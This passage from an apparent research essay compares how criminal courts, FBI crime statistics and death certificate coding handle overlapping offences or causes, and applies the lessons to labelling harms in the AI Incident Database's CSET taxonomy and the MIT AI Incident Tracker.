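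The BGH decided that courts should always name both offences, the burglary and the property damage. Burglary does not always involve damage, since a burglar can push a window open without breaking it. The two offences may also have different victims. In a rented flat, the jewellery belongs to the tenant and the window to the landlord, so a verdict for theft alone would leave out the landlord. The judges did not limit the rule to such cases because they did not want the verdict to depend on who owned what. A fixed rule also saved courts from investigating ownership, which would help a database editor with only a news report even more.

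The forgery and burglary decisions are easier to reconcile if one considers what a reader can infer from each label. Altering a genuine document always damages it, but a burglary can happen without a broken window.

German courts sometimes disagree about whether two offences cover the same wrongdoing. The 2025 decision concerned a man without medical training who carried out amputations at his victims' request. One offence covered his use of a dangerous instrument and another the permanent injuries. Under an older line of cases, he would be convicted only of the second. The court's second criminal panel wanted to convict of both, because a severe injury can occur without a dangerous instrument, and asked the other panels whether they would object. Both offences protect bodily integrity, so even the German method can apply two labels to harm to one interest.

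### A forged identity card

Suppose a woman obtains a stolen scan of Anna Weber's identity card. She uses an image generator to replace Anna's photograph with her own, prints a convincing plastic card and opens a bank account in Anna's name. The bank grants her a €5,000 overdraft, and she withdraws the money and disappears.

At least three German offences could apply. Each protects a different interest and requires a fact that the others do not.

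| Offence | Interest | Fact that the other two do not require |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Property | The deception caused a financial loss |
| Forgery | Reliability of documents | Someone made or used a false document |
| Unlawful processing of personal data | Privacy | The data concerned a real person and were not public |

Changing one fact at a time shows that the offences are separate. If the bank spots the fake, the forgery is complete but the fraud is only an attempt. If the woman obtains the money by lying on the telephone, she commits fraud but not forgery. If the image generator produces a fictional person for the card, she can still commit fraud and forgery, but she does not misuse anyone's data.

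All three offences would therefore pass the tests in Čelebići and *Blockburger*. A German court would probably name them all too, because none covers the whole wrong. In the 2019 verdict on the driving reports, the court convicted the same defendant of a similar combination, counterfeiting money together with fraud. Fraud and forgery each normally carry up to five years in prison, and the data offence up to two. Under section 52 the maximum would be five years rather than the combined twelve. If the woman had stolen the scan herself months earlier, that might be a separate act, and the rules on aggregate sentences would apply.

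The label for forgery would not depend on her use of AI, since a card made with scissors and glue would violate the same interest. The technology would matter more if the bank asked for a video call and she used a deepfake of Anna's face. German lawyers have been discussing whether such imitations need their own offence. A 2025 issue of the criminal policy journal KriPoZ has an article by Fabian Teichmann on protecting personality against deepfakes and another by Johannes Härtlein on a proposed section 201b. The proposal would punish anyone who violates another person's right of personality by giving others a realistic computer-made image or recording of that person. It would add a fourth interest to the example, Anna's control over her own likeness, and a further fact, the realistic imitation of a living person.

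### A rule for labelling incidents

These cases suggest that incident databases should add a second label only if it rests on a fact that the first does not require. This rule is an inference from decisions about criminal convictions, and none of the judges proposed it for incident data.

Let *R*(*a*) be everything a coder must establish before using label *a*, including whatever those facts imply. A coder who has already chosen *a* may add *b* if

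*R*(*b*) ⊄ *R*(*a*)

which means that *b* requires something that *a* does not. Applied only once, the rule gives different results depending on where the coder starts. Someone who begins with "murder" from Čelebići may add "wilful killing", because it requires the victim to be a protected person. Someone who begins with "wilful killing" may not add "murder". The coder therefore has to check in both directions, as the appeal judges did, and keep only the more specific label if the other adds nothing.

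In the tax-office case, the money label requires that someone lost money, the data label that account details reached the fraudsters, and the trust label that people rely on the office less. None of these facts implies another, so all three labels remain.

The rule works only if every label's definition lists the facts it requires. Criminal codes have such definitions, but if a database's codebook gives only a label such as "privacy" or "societal harm", coders would have to decide as they went along which facts the label requires.

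Even with good definitions, the rule shares the American problem of allowing several labels for one interest. If a database has separate labels for stolen savings and unauthorised loans, the same fraud can receive both, and an analyst who adds them up will count the financial harm twice. Requiring the labels to concern different interests, as one of the grounds in Akayesu does, would prevent this.

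The rule can also leave out an interest that was harmed. Suppose a database has a label for identity theft, defined as the use of a real person's private data to obtain money. The labels "privacy" and "money" then require no additional fact, so the forged-card case would carry only the label "identity theft". A lawyer reading the verdict would know what the offence includes, but someone searching the database for privacy harms would miss the case unless its editors had linked the specific label to the general ones. Courts have a partial remedy, since Puppe notes that subsidiary and consumed offences still count in sentencing.

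A single fact can harm two interests. If police arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition error, the arrest alone could justify one label for liberty and another for civil rights. Neither label requires a further fact, so the distinct-fact rule allows only one and gives no reason to prefer either. The test in Akayesu would allow both because the interests differ. Allowing both is better for a database of harms, which suggests using the distinct-fact rule as a check against duplicates rather than as a complete test.

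The rule also does not help when there is a second victim. Section 52 covers an act that violates the same statute more than once, so a German court can record in its verdict that an offender defrauded two people. But a set of labels can contain "money" only once, even if the forged card made Anna lose a mortgage as well as costing the bank its €5,000, so the database needs a separate field for victims.

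Another difficulty is that some offences require no harm. Forgery is complete when someone makes a false identity card in order to deceive, even if nobody relies on it, so a conviction doesn't show that people trust identity cards less. HRRS, a German journal of criminal case law, reports a decision under which courts name an attempted burglary of a private home alongside a completed burglary elsewhere, so that the verdict reflects the law's protection of the home. A database that copied this practice would have to mark which interests were harmed and which were only endangered.

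The strictest parts of the legal tests exist to protect defendants. A second conviction can lengthen a sentence or damage someone's record, so judges have reason to leave out a doubtful offence. An extra database label carries no punishment. If it is wrong, it inflates a count, but if a correct label is missing, later researchers cannot find the harm. Editors can therefore accept weaker evidence than a criminal court would, provided they record how strong it is.

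Prosecutors face a problem closer to that of a coder working from the first news reports. The judges in Čelebići allowed them to charge overlapping offences because nobody can know which charges the evidence will support before hearing it. An editor could likewise enter "money", "data" and "trust" as provisional labels on the day the tax-office story appears, and remove any that later evidence does not support.

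## One code or several in crime and death statistics

A German judge can name six offences in one verdict, but statisticians have to reduce millions of cases to a table. For most of the last century, American officials did this for crime by counting only one offence per incident. Published death statistics also give one cause per death. Officials in both fields now keep the other codes too, so researchers can measure how much a single code leaves out.

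### The hierarchy rule

In 1930 the FBI began collecting monthly crime totals from police forces, under what it later called the Summary Reporting System. The totals covered seven offences, which the FBI ranked in this order: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (ordinary theft) and motor vehicle theft. Under the hierarchy rule, police counted only the highest-ranked offence in each incident. The FBI's *Summary System*, a set of questions and answers for police, gives the example of a bank robber who hits a teller with his handgun, runs outside and steals a car. The police would report one robbery, and the offence counts would leave out the assault and the car theft.

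The rule had exceptions. Police always reported arson, added to the list in 1979, and two human trafficking offences, added in 2013. If someone stole a truck with camping equipment inside, police reported a vehicle theft, even though larceny ranked higher on the list. *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (Rantala 2000), a Bureau of Justice Statistics study of 1,131 police agencies, found that some agencies ranked larceny first in such cases and so undercounted stolen vehicles.

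Even when only one type of offence was recorded per incident, the totals were not counts of incidents, because police counted murders, rapes and aggravated assaults once per victim and robberies once per incident. Beating two people in a car park counted as two assaults, but robbing them counted as one robbery.

The reason for the rule was probably practical. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025) traces it to the limits of a paper-based system. The FBI also only wanted to see whether crime in general was rising or falling. It chose offences that were serious or common and that people were likely to report. For that purpose, consistent recording by clerks from year to year mattered more than a complete list.

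The FBI used to add the seven counts into a Crime Index, which was easy to calculate because each incident had one code. According to the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015), the bureau dropped the term in 2003 after questioning whether the total was a valid measure, since a town with two murders scored the same as a town with two burglaries.

### Recording every offence

Since 1991 the FBI has also accepted data through the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). Police submit a record of each incident that lists up to ten offences and gives details of the property, victims, offenders and arrests. Each victim's entry lists the offences against that victim.

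Linking victims to offences can record an interest that the offence label leaves out. In *Robbery Victim vs Robbery Victims*, the Arkansas Department of Public Safety tells police to report a bank robbery as one offence with at least two victims, the bank and the teller the robber threatened with a gun. Police also record the weapon and any injuries. The record covers both interests that the offence of robbery protects, although it lists only one robbery. In the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the NIBRS data contain 149,332 robberies with 190,927 victims.

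Police using NIBRS still leave out an offence that forms part of another, much as German judges do. They don't normally add an assault to a robbery of the same person, or a larceny to a burglary. This works only if everyone defines the offences the same way. In the 1996 data, Rantala found more than 8,200 incidents recorded as both burglary and larceny, most of which should have been burglary alone. Some state codes define burglary as breaking and entering only, so police there added a larceny whenever something was missing. Others required police to record every crime with which a suspect might be charged. Three of the nine states in the study had 17% of the larcenies but 80% of these combinations. In those three states, much of the apparent gain from recording several offences was double counting. Their larceny rates were on average 19.1% higher under NIBRS than under the summary system,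 compared with 3.4% across all nine.

### The measured effect of the rule

The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) converted a year of NIBRS data to the summary format, including the hierarchy rule. Both counts come from the same incidents, so changes in crime or in people's willingness to report it cannot explain the difference between them.

| Offence | NIBRS count | Count under the summary rules | Change without the hierarchy rule |
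|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6,590 | 6,590 | 0.0% |
| Rape | 64,041 | 62,657 | +2.2% |
| Robbery | 92,934 | 92,365 | +0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | 337,793 | 333,793 | +1.2% |
| Burglary | 476,549 | 487,353 | −2.2% |
| Larceny | 2,193,678 | 2,119,244 | +3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 318,516 | 304,800 | +4.5% |

The rule removes an offence only when a higher-ranked one occurs in the same incident. If that happens to a share *q* of an offence's full count, dropping the rule raises the published count by

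*q* / (1 − *q*)

For motor vehicle theft, *q* is 13,716 / 318,516, or about 4.3%, which gives the 4.5% in the table. Murder has a *q* of zero because no offense outranks it. Robbery has a small *q* because only murder and rape outrank it, and few robbers commit either. Aggravated assault would lose far more if police did not already treat it as part of robbery under both systems. Larceny and vehicle theft lose the most because they rank lowest and often accompany a higher-ranked offense.

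Burglary counts fell under NIBRS because of a different rule. When thieves break into ten units of a storage facility, police using NIBRS report one burglary, whereas under the summary system they reported ten. This change outweighed the effect of dropping the hierarchy rule. In its earlier comparison, on 2014 data, the FBI left the number of premises out of the calculation, and burglary rose by 1.0%.

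The figure for rape is doubtful. The FBI says the 1,384 missing rapes occurred in the same incident as a murder. That would be up to one for every five murders in the data, but the 2014 comparison found only 12. A more likely explanation is a difference in how the two formats count sexual offences, though the FBI does not mention one.

Across all seven offences, the NIBRS total is about 2.4% higher. The loss is small for a rule that discards every offence but one, mainly because 88.4% of the incidents involved only one offence. The comparison also covers only the seven offences on the old list. In 2014, 10.6% of incidents involved several offences, but the hierarchy rule affected just 1.1%. Most of the others presumably included at least one offence such as vandalism or drug possession, which the summary system counted only when police made an arrest, so the short list of categories hid more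 than the hierarchy rule did.

A percentage also does not show which facts about an incident were left out. The FBI describes two men who attack a woman in a park. One takes her wallet at gunpoint and the other rapes her. Under the summary system, police would report only the rape. Omitting one robbery hardly changes the national total, but a researcher cannot use the summary data to find out how often robbery and rape occur together.

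The national averages also hide large local differences. Rantala gives the example of a town with two robberies in a year, one committed during a murder. Without the hierarchy rule, its robbery count doubles from one to two. In 90% of the cases she studied (each case was one agency in one year), the overall crime rate differed by 5.5% or less. For vehicle theft, only 80% of cases stayed within that range. The Congressional Research Service also describes a 2022 study by Susan Parker, who found that the summary system may substantially underestimate gun violence. The hierarchy rule contributed to this but was not the main cause.

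### What happened to the series

Many police chiefs were reluctant to switch to NIBRS because they expected the public to mistake fuller recording for a rise in crime. In 2015, the FBI responded by converting NIBRS data back to the summary format and reapplying the hierarchy rule whenever it calculated trends. An agency could then publish both series side by side. Old summary totals cannot be converted to NIBRS format because they do not contain the offences that the hierarchy rule discarded.

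Consultants had suggested a similar compromise in the Bureau of Justice Statistics and FBI's 1985 *Blueprint for the Future of the Uniform Crime Reporting Program*. They recommended dropping the rule but having police list the highest-ranked offence first, so that users could tell primary from secondary offences. This is the primary-plus-secondary design, with a fixed ranking to choose the primary offence.

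In *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2016), a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later took a stricter position. It called it "inherently wasteful" to discard information through an arbitrary hierarchy rule. The panel still wants categories to be mutually exclusive, but applies that requirement to each offence rather than to the whole incident. It accepts that someone might flag one offence as the most serious, provided the others stay in the record.

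The series eventually broke, but for another reason. In January 2021 the FBI tried to stop accepting summary data before many agencies were ready. Only 62.7% of agencies, covering 64.8% of the population, submitted NIBRS data for that year. The FBI warns that its 2021 estimates are not nationally representative and should not be compared with those for other years. It accepted both formats again for 2022. By 2025, NIBRS agencies covered 89.5% of the population and summary agencies another 6.7%. According to *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026), the programme now uses NIBRS data to produce national estimates at both the incident and the summary level.

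Redefining a single category also changed one crime series more than dropping the hierarchy rule would have. In 2013 the FBI began collecting data under a broader definition of rape, which included male victims for the first time. The estimated national rate rose from 26.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013, an increase of 36%. Anyone planning to change an incident database might therefore worry more about redefining categories and losing contributors than about adding labels.

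### One underlying cause of death

People usually have several health problems when they die. Most countries code death certificates with the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and in their main tables they count each death under one underlying cause. The WHO defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death or, for deaths from accidents or violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

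The doctor or coroner who fills in the death certificate enters the condition that directly caused the death on the top line of Part I, whatever caused that on the next line, and so on down to the condition that began the sequence. Part II is for other significant conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of the sequence. Software now codes most certificates, and human coders handle the rest. Coding begins with the lowest completed line of Part I. If that condition could have led to everything above it, it is normally selected as the starting point. If the sequence makes no medical sense, ICD rules give another starting point, and further rules can replace a vague entry with a more specific one. The remaining conditions stay on file as contributing causes. The American national file holds up to twenty conditions per death.

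If a woman dies of kidney failure and her doctor enters diabetes on the line below as its cause, diabetes is the underlying cause. If a man with diabetes dies of a heart attack, and his doctor enters coronary artery disease as its cause and puts diabetes in Part II, his death counts under heart disease, with diabetes as a contributing cause. Another doctor might have written diabetes at the bottom of Part I, as the cause of the artery disease, and the coders would then normally have selected diabetes. The man's death would be counted under a different disease in the national table, even though the two doctors agree about which diseases he had.

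The choice makes a very large difference for diabetes in US figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Year | Diabetes as underlying cause | Diabetes mentioned anywhere | Underlying as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87,647 | 282,801 | 31% |
| 2021 | 103,294 | 399,401 | 26% |
| Change | +18% | +41% | |

In 2021, counting only underlying causes left out about three quarters of the deaths in which a certifier thought diabetes had played a part. It also understated the increase in these deaths. Many people with diabetes died of Covid-19, which coders recorded as the underlying cause, so diabetes appeared only as a contributing cause in most of the additional deaths.

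This loss is far greater than any in the crime figures because diabetes so often contributes to a death that something else began, whereas most recorded crimes occur alone. The loss from using a single code therefore depends on how often categories occur together and how often a given category comes second. The FBI's 2.4% would be a poor estimate of the loss for a set of AI incidents in which most that damage trust also cost people money.

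A mention of diabetes on a death certificate shows only that the certifier thought it relevant, and many certifiers leave it out. In 2011 the CDC summarised studies in which only about 35 to 40% of people who had diabetes when they died had it listed anywhere on their death certificates.

### The case for a primary code

Defenders of a single underlying cause first point out that the counts add up to the number of deaths, as they would with any single label. About 3.46 million people died in the United States in 2021, and the counts of underlying causes sum to that total. Counting every cause mentioned on death certificates would give a higher total unless statisticians divided each death into fractions.

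A single code also protects a series from changes in how much people write. If doctors begin listing four conditions where they used to list two, mentions of many diseases will rise even though nobody's health has changed, but each death will still have one underlying cause. This protection lasts only while the selection rules stay the same. When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD, statisticians coded deaths from 1996 under both. About 30% fewer were assigned to influenza and pneumonia under the tenth revision, mostly because coders more often had to treat pneumonia as a consequence of another condition. The statisticians published ratios so researchers could connect the old series to the new one. According to the National Academies, WHO member states agreed in the 1990s to make minor updates to the ICD every year, larger ones every three years and, as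 a goal, a thorough revision every ten.

The WHO justifies recording the underlying cause by arguing that the most effective way to prevent a death is to stop the cause that set off the others. If an elderly man falls on the stairs, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, the underlying cause is the fall. A handrail might have prevented the fall, the fracture and the pneumonia. The hierarchy rule has no such justification, since it selects the most serious offence regardless of which one led to the others.

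The argument from prevention is good when events form a single chain, but the events in the tax-office case don't. Protecting the account data would have prevented the loss of money, but not necessarily the loss of trust, which followed from news of the calls.

Coders of death statistics also avoid the hardest part of the problem, deciding whether one harm matters more than another, because every condition on a certificate helps to explain the same death. They choose only among causes, so the underlying-cause rule is a good precedent for a field that names the main cause of an AI incident but a weaker one for a field that names its main harm.

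Keeping the contributing causes lets researchers answer questions that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate. For example, when someone in the United States dies of an accidental overdose, the underlying cause is coded as accidental poisoning by a broad class of drugs that includes both heroin and fentanyl. The specific type of drug appears only in the other codes on the record. Statisticians used those codes to find that 70,601 of the 106,699 overdose deaths in 2021 involved synthetic opioids other than methadone, mainly fentanyl. With only the underlying cause, they would have seen overdoses rising for years but could not have told which drug was responsible.

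## The CSET harm taxonomy in the AI Incident Database

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which has been public since November 2020. The database stores the account of an incident separately from any classification of it, so outside groups can classify the same incident in different ways. One such group, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classified incidents by the harm they did.

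### Incidents and the taxonomies applied to them

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident record is the editors' own account of an event, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Several reports can support one incident, so if a victim later sues, the lawsuit becomes another report rather than a new incident. Editors also tag the AI system's developer and deployer, the systems involved and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. They record what sources allege and don't rule on every claim.

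A taxonomy is an extra set of fields that an outside group fills in for incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's *List of taxonomies* includes three in use. CSET's covers harms, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers technical causes, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository covers the domain of a risk and how it arose. Each taxonomy is the responsibility of the group that contributes it.

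GMF annotators can give an incident many labels and mark each as known or only potential. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports that they recorded an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents. They marked just over half of all their annotations as only potential, since news reports rarely explain how a system failed.

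*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) explains that the database hosts several taxonomies, rather than one official version, because reasonable parties can have good grounds for classifying an incident differently. This works well when people have different questions. An engineer can look up why a system failed and a policy analyst can look up whom it hurt, and neither has to give up a category for the other. Hosting several taxonomies doesn't help when two annotators disagree while using the same one, so each taxonomy still needs firm definitions.

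Hosting several taxonomies also makes it harder to cover every incident with each of them. McGregor wrote in 2021 that CSET had applied its first taxonomy to every incident then in the database. Sidhu and colleagues point out that by 2026 no taxonomy covered the full collection. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications and 188 with GMF classifications, out of more than 750. Comparing harms with technical causes requires both classifications, so a researcher could have done it for at most 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database.

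### The four elements of an AI harm

CSET's current taxonomy is a version of a more general framework that Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, designed for any collection of incidents. They developed it after a year of annotating about 100 incidents from the database. An AI harm must have four elements:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue that
3. has a direct link to the behaviour of
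4. an AI system.

The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred. A harm issue is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring.

The direct link means the harm would not have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, although the train used AI. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in the self-driving Uber that hit her was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

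Each user of the framework must define "AI system." For the AI Incident Database, CSET included machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excluded statistical formulas and fixed rules. Its definition therefore excludes a formula for estimating kidney function that contained a multiplier for race, even though the formula underestimated the risk to African-American patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people.

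These requirements exclude more incidents in some sectors than in others. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the incidents that CSET annotated with those that met its definition of AI harm. Health and social work falls from 15 incidents to 7, and education from 15 to 6, but law enforcement only from 16 to 14. Someone who used only the stricter counts would conclude that law enforcement had twice as many incidents as health and social work, although CSET annotated almost equal numbers in the two sectors. The charts don't show which element of the definition the excluded incidents lacked.

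### Why CSET separates tangible from intangible harm

Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. The framework's tangible categories cover injuries and dangers to people's health, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, although its consequences sometimes can. The suggested categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase also mention psychological harm, damage to reputation and loss of trust. Users can add their own categories.

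A single harm is either tangible or intangible, but an incident can involve both kinds, and one kind can lead to the other. For instance, a person who suffers psychological harm may have to pay for treatment.

Hoffmann and Frase give two main reasons for separating tangible harms from the rest. Different groups define tangible harms more consistently and find it harder to dispute that they occurred. It is also easier to tell whether a tangible harm happened or only might have happened. CSET hoped the separation would produce figures that organisations with different values could accept and share.

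Their experience supports the first reason, since annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In 2020, for example, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Even courts differ over some intangible harms. Hoffmann and Frase note that people look for the most favorable country in which to sue for libel.

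The version of the taxonomy for the AI Incident Database has three levels of tangible harm, plus a category for incidents that involve none. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, annotators record a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, they record a near miss. If the junction is empty, they record an issue, because the same fault could injure someone later. CSET did not apply these levels to intangible harm because the distinctions were less clear and news reports often lacked the necessary detail.

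CSET also reduced the intangible harms to three types "of special interest": detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose them because they occurred fairly often, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They acknowledged that privacy violations and psychological harm were also relevant and that future editions might include them.

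### What annotators can record

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists more than fifty fields. Annotators may enter several values for the sector, the location, the AI system's data inputs and the basis for unequal harm, such as race or age. Most harm fields take one answer. Annotators choose one level of tangible harm, then answer separate questions about differential treatment, detrimental content and violations of rights.

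The CSET taxonomy records overlapping harms through multi-label classification, with a separate question for each kind of intangible harm. An annotator can answer yes to every question and also record a tangible harm, without deciding which harm matters most.

The tangible side is less flexible. If one person loses money and another narrowly escapes injury, the annotator must still choose a single level for the incident. The fields for deaths and injuries must stay at zero unless the harm is to physical health or safety, which implies that annotators also note the type of harm. The list has an entry for this, "Characterizing Entities and the Harm", but its definition only repeats its name. The taxonomy has no separate field for the amount of money lost.

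According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, CSET's first edition instead had one "Harm type" field that could hold several types, and one severity rating for the whole incident. "Moderate" severity could mean a non-fatal injury or a material effect on someone's finances or civil liberties, so the rating did not show which interest was harmed. The list of types did include psychological harm, which has no question of its own in the second edition. Annotators recorded psychological harm in 18 of about 100 incidents and financial harm in 12.

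The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, whose boundaries the database's editors found hard to define, shows what the second edition can capture. The tax authority's model for predicting fraud treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, and the authority falsely accused thousands of families.

The families meet the first of CSET's four elements because someone could in principle identify them, which CSET requires for tangible harm. They also suffered a harm event, because the authority stopped their benefits and many fell into debt. A direct link between the model and the harm is plausible but harder to prove, since nobody can rerun the decisions without the model. Paeth and colleagues regard this uncertainty as probably unavoidable in incident analysis. The fourth element is an AI system, and to meet CSET's definition the model must have done more than apply fixed rules.

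Hoffmann and Frase classify the debts as tangible financial loss and the disproportionate accusations against immigrant families as intangible harm. The other answers in the table follow from the field definitions. The tax-office case is invented and included for comparison.

| Question | Dutch benefits scandal | Tax-office case |
|---|---|---|
| Level of tangible harm | Harm occurred: debt and lost benefits | Harm occurred: stolen money |
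| Differential treatment? | Yes | No |
| On what basis? | Nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status | None |
| Violation of rights or democratic norms? | Yes | Arguable |
| Detrimental content? | No | Yes: the cloned voice |
| Effect on access to public services? | Yes | Arguable: people avoid the phone line |
| Intangible harm of special interest? | Yes | Yes |
| Infringement of privacy? | No such question | No such question |
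| Loss of trust in an institution? | No such question | No such question |

The Dutch record keeps both harms, whereas a single-label scheme would have forced annotators to choose one. The record would still leave out a good deal. The field for whether an incident particularly affected a minor could show that children were involved, but not that some of them went into foster care. The scandal also brought down the government, according to Paeth and colleagues, but no field records a loss of confidence in the tax authority or the state.

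The tax-office record is more misleading. An annotator would record the money as tangible harm. The exposed account data would count as a harm only if the annotator regarded the exposure as a violation of civil or human rights, and even then someone searching the database could not tell it from a wrongful arrest. Annotators can list "Personally Identifiable Information" among the system's data inputs, but that field doesn't record whether anyone's privacy was harmed. Here the voice-cloning program took in recordings of the official, while the victims gave their data to the fraudsters.

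The record would still show an intangible harm, but for the wrong reason. Deepfakes and identity misrepresentation are examples of detrimental content, so the cloned voice alone justifies a "yes". Yet the codebook notes that such content is often not harmful in itself but can lead to harm. The annotator would in effect have recorded the fraudsters' method as a harm, and an analyst who saw one tangible and one intangible harm might assume that the intangible one was the loss of data or trust.

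### Procedure and coverage

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues reviewed their annotations, and the team checked a random selection before publication. Under the codebook, annotators should record discrimination only when there is clear evidence of it, and mark the answer as unsure if accounts conflict.

CSET added questions about the setting of an incident to reduce disagreement among annotators. Before deciding whether tangible harm occurred, annotators answer eight questions, including whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the incident was only a test. Paeth and colleagues report that such questions helped, but neither they nor Hoffmann and Frase give any measure of agreement, such as kappa. This is a serious gap because the taxonomy's central division, between tangible and intangible harm, rests on the claim that annotators agree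 more about tangible harm. The database has separate field lists for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. If their original answers are also available, someone could calculate agreement on each question and test that claim.

CSET (2023) reports in the notes to its online repository, which it later updated, that the taxonomy covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. CSET then discontinued the work. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) refers to more than 200 annotated incidents, which is closer to the 214 that Paeth and colleagues found in the database. The larger figure may include annotations that CSET never published.

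Hoffmann adds that CSET did not select these incidents at random, so they did not represent the database even at the time. If a fifth of them involved financial loss, nobody could infer that a fifth of the whole database did. The database also relies on journalists, who report some kinds of harm more than others. Hoffmann later drew a fresh random sample of 200 incidents to check a new classification of how AI causes harm.

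CSET does not say why it stopped, but the workload must have been heavy. It annotated nearly 300 incidents in two years, or about 12 a month, and each incident had more than fifty fields and two annotators. Editors added 279 incidents to the database in roughly the first nine months of 2025, or about 30 a month, so at its old pace CSET would have fallen further behind every month. By October 2025 the database had more than 1,200 incidents, and even the higher figure for CSET's work is less than a quarter of that.

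Under the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), the AI Incident Database's editors now prefer taxonomies that have a manageable number of categories and have already been applied to existing incidents. They also prefer organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents. CSET's taxonomy would no longer meet the preference for continued use, however careful its annotations were.

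### Money, privacy and trust

CSET's divide makes financial loss easier to record than a loss of privacy or trust. Annotators have a scale for financial harm that includes near misses. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam just before she transfers her money, which annotators could record as a near miss. If the fraudsters had almost obtained her medical records instead, the annotators would have had no question about privacy to answer and no way to record a near miss.

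CSET may have thought privacy important, but its annotators worked from news reports, and a field they could not fill in consistently would have added noise. A database with reliable figures for injury and financial loss is more useful than one in which every figure depends on who coded it.

But tangibility is only a rough guide to whether a harm can be verified. If a company's server logs record that a stranger downloaded 10,000 patient files, the breach of privacy is well documented, even though nothing material has changed. Financial loss can be much less certain. CSET defines it as the inability to keep, have or get something monetary, which could include the wages lost by someone a faulty hiring program rejected. To verify that loss, an annotator would need to know that the person would otherwise have got the job. Hoffmann and Frase partly concede this when they say that bias, misinformation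 and rights violations are relatively easy to assess despite being intangible.

Annotators could therefore judge the strength of the evidence separately from the type of harm, as they do in GMF with the labels "known" and "potential". They would label the leaked files a known harm to privacy and the lost wages a potential financial harm. In the tax-office case, they could label the loss of trust "potential" instead of leaving it out, until someone had counted the unanswered calls.

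CSET's taxonomy also records little about how serious each harm was. It counts deaths and injuries but has no comparable measure for the other interests. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread to the framework. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now has severity scores for 13 categories, ten of them based on CSET's.

The database's editors have since filled part of the gap. In the 1 October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor add "Privacy" and "Epistemic integrity" to the tags for harmed parties, alongside people, groups and institutions. The second tag is for incidents that make it harder for a particular audience or institution to know or verify something. In the tax-office case, an editor could tag the victims, the tax office, "Privacy" and "Epistemic integrity", the last because taxpayers can no longer tell whether a caller is genuine.

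These tags belong to the basic incident record, so they don't depend on an outside group's funding or staff. But they have no levels, and they mainly apply to new incidents and to old ones that editors happen to revise. The number of incidents tagged "Privacy" will probably rise after October 2026 even if AI systems expose no more data than before, much as the FBI's rape figures rose when it adopted a broader definition.

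## The MIT AI Incident Tracker

CSET's annotators stopped after nearly 300 incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models instead of annotators, so it can cover the whole AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the database's size as 1,600 incidents. The Initiative, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the Tracker's results, and Arcola AI builds and runs the software.

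The tracker combines two designs by giving each incident a single risk label, made up of one domain and one subdomain, and a severity score for every type of harm. The tax-office case would appear once in the list of risks, under malicious actors, but its scores could show both financial harm and harm to privacy.

### Seven domains of risk

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) designed the domains in *The AI Risk Repository* to organise what other people had written about the dangers of AI, not to classify incidents. They extracted 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications, started with the scheme that fitted these risks best, and changed its categories until they could place the rest. The result was seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table compares each domain's share of the repository's risks with its share of the tracker's incidents, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional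 Lorenz Zonoids* counts in the data of 10 June 2026.

| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Share of risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content | 15% | 243 (16%) |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 12% | 112 (7%) |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 4% | 196 (13%) |
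| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 567 (38%) |
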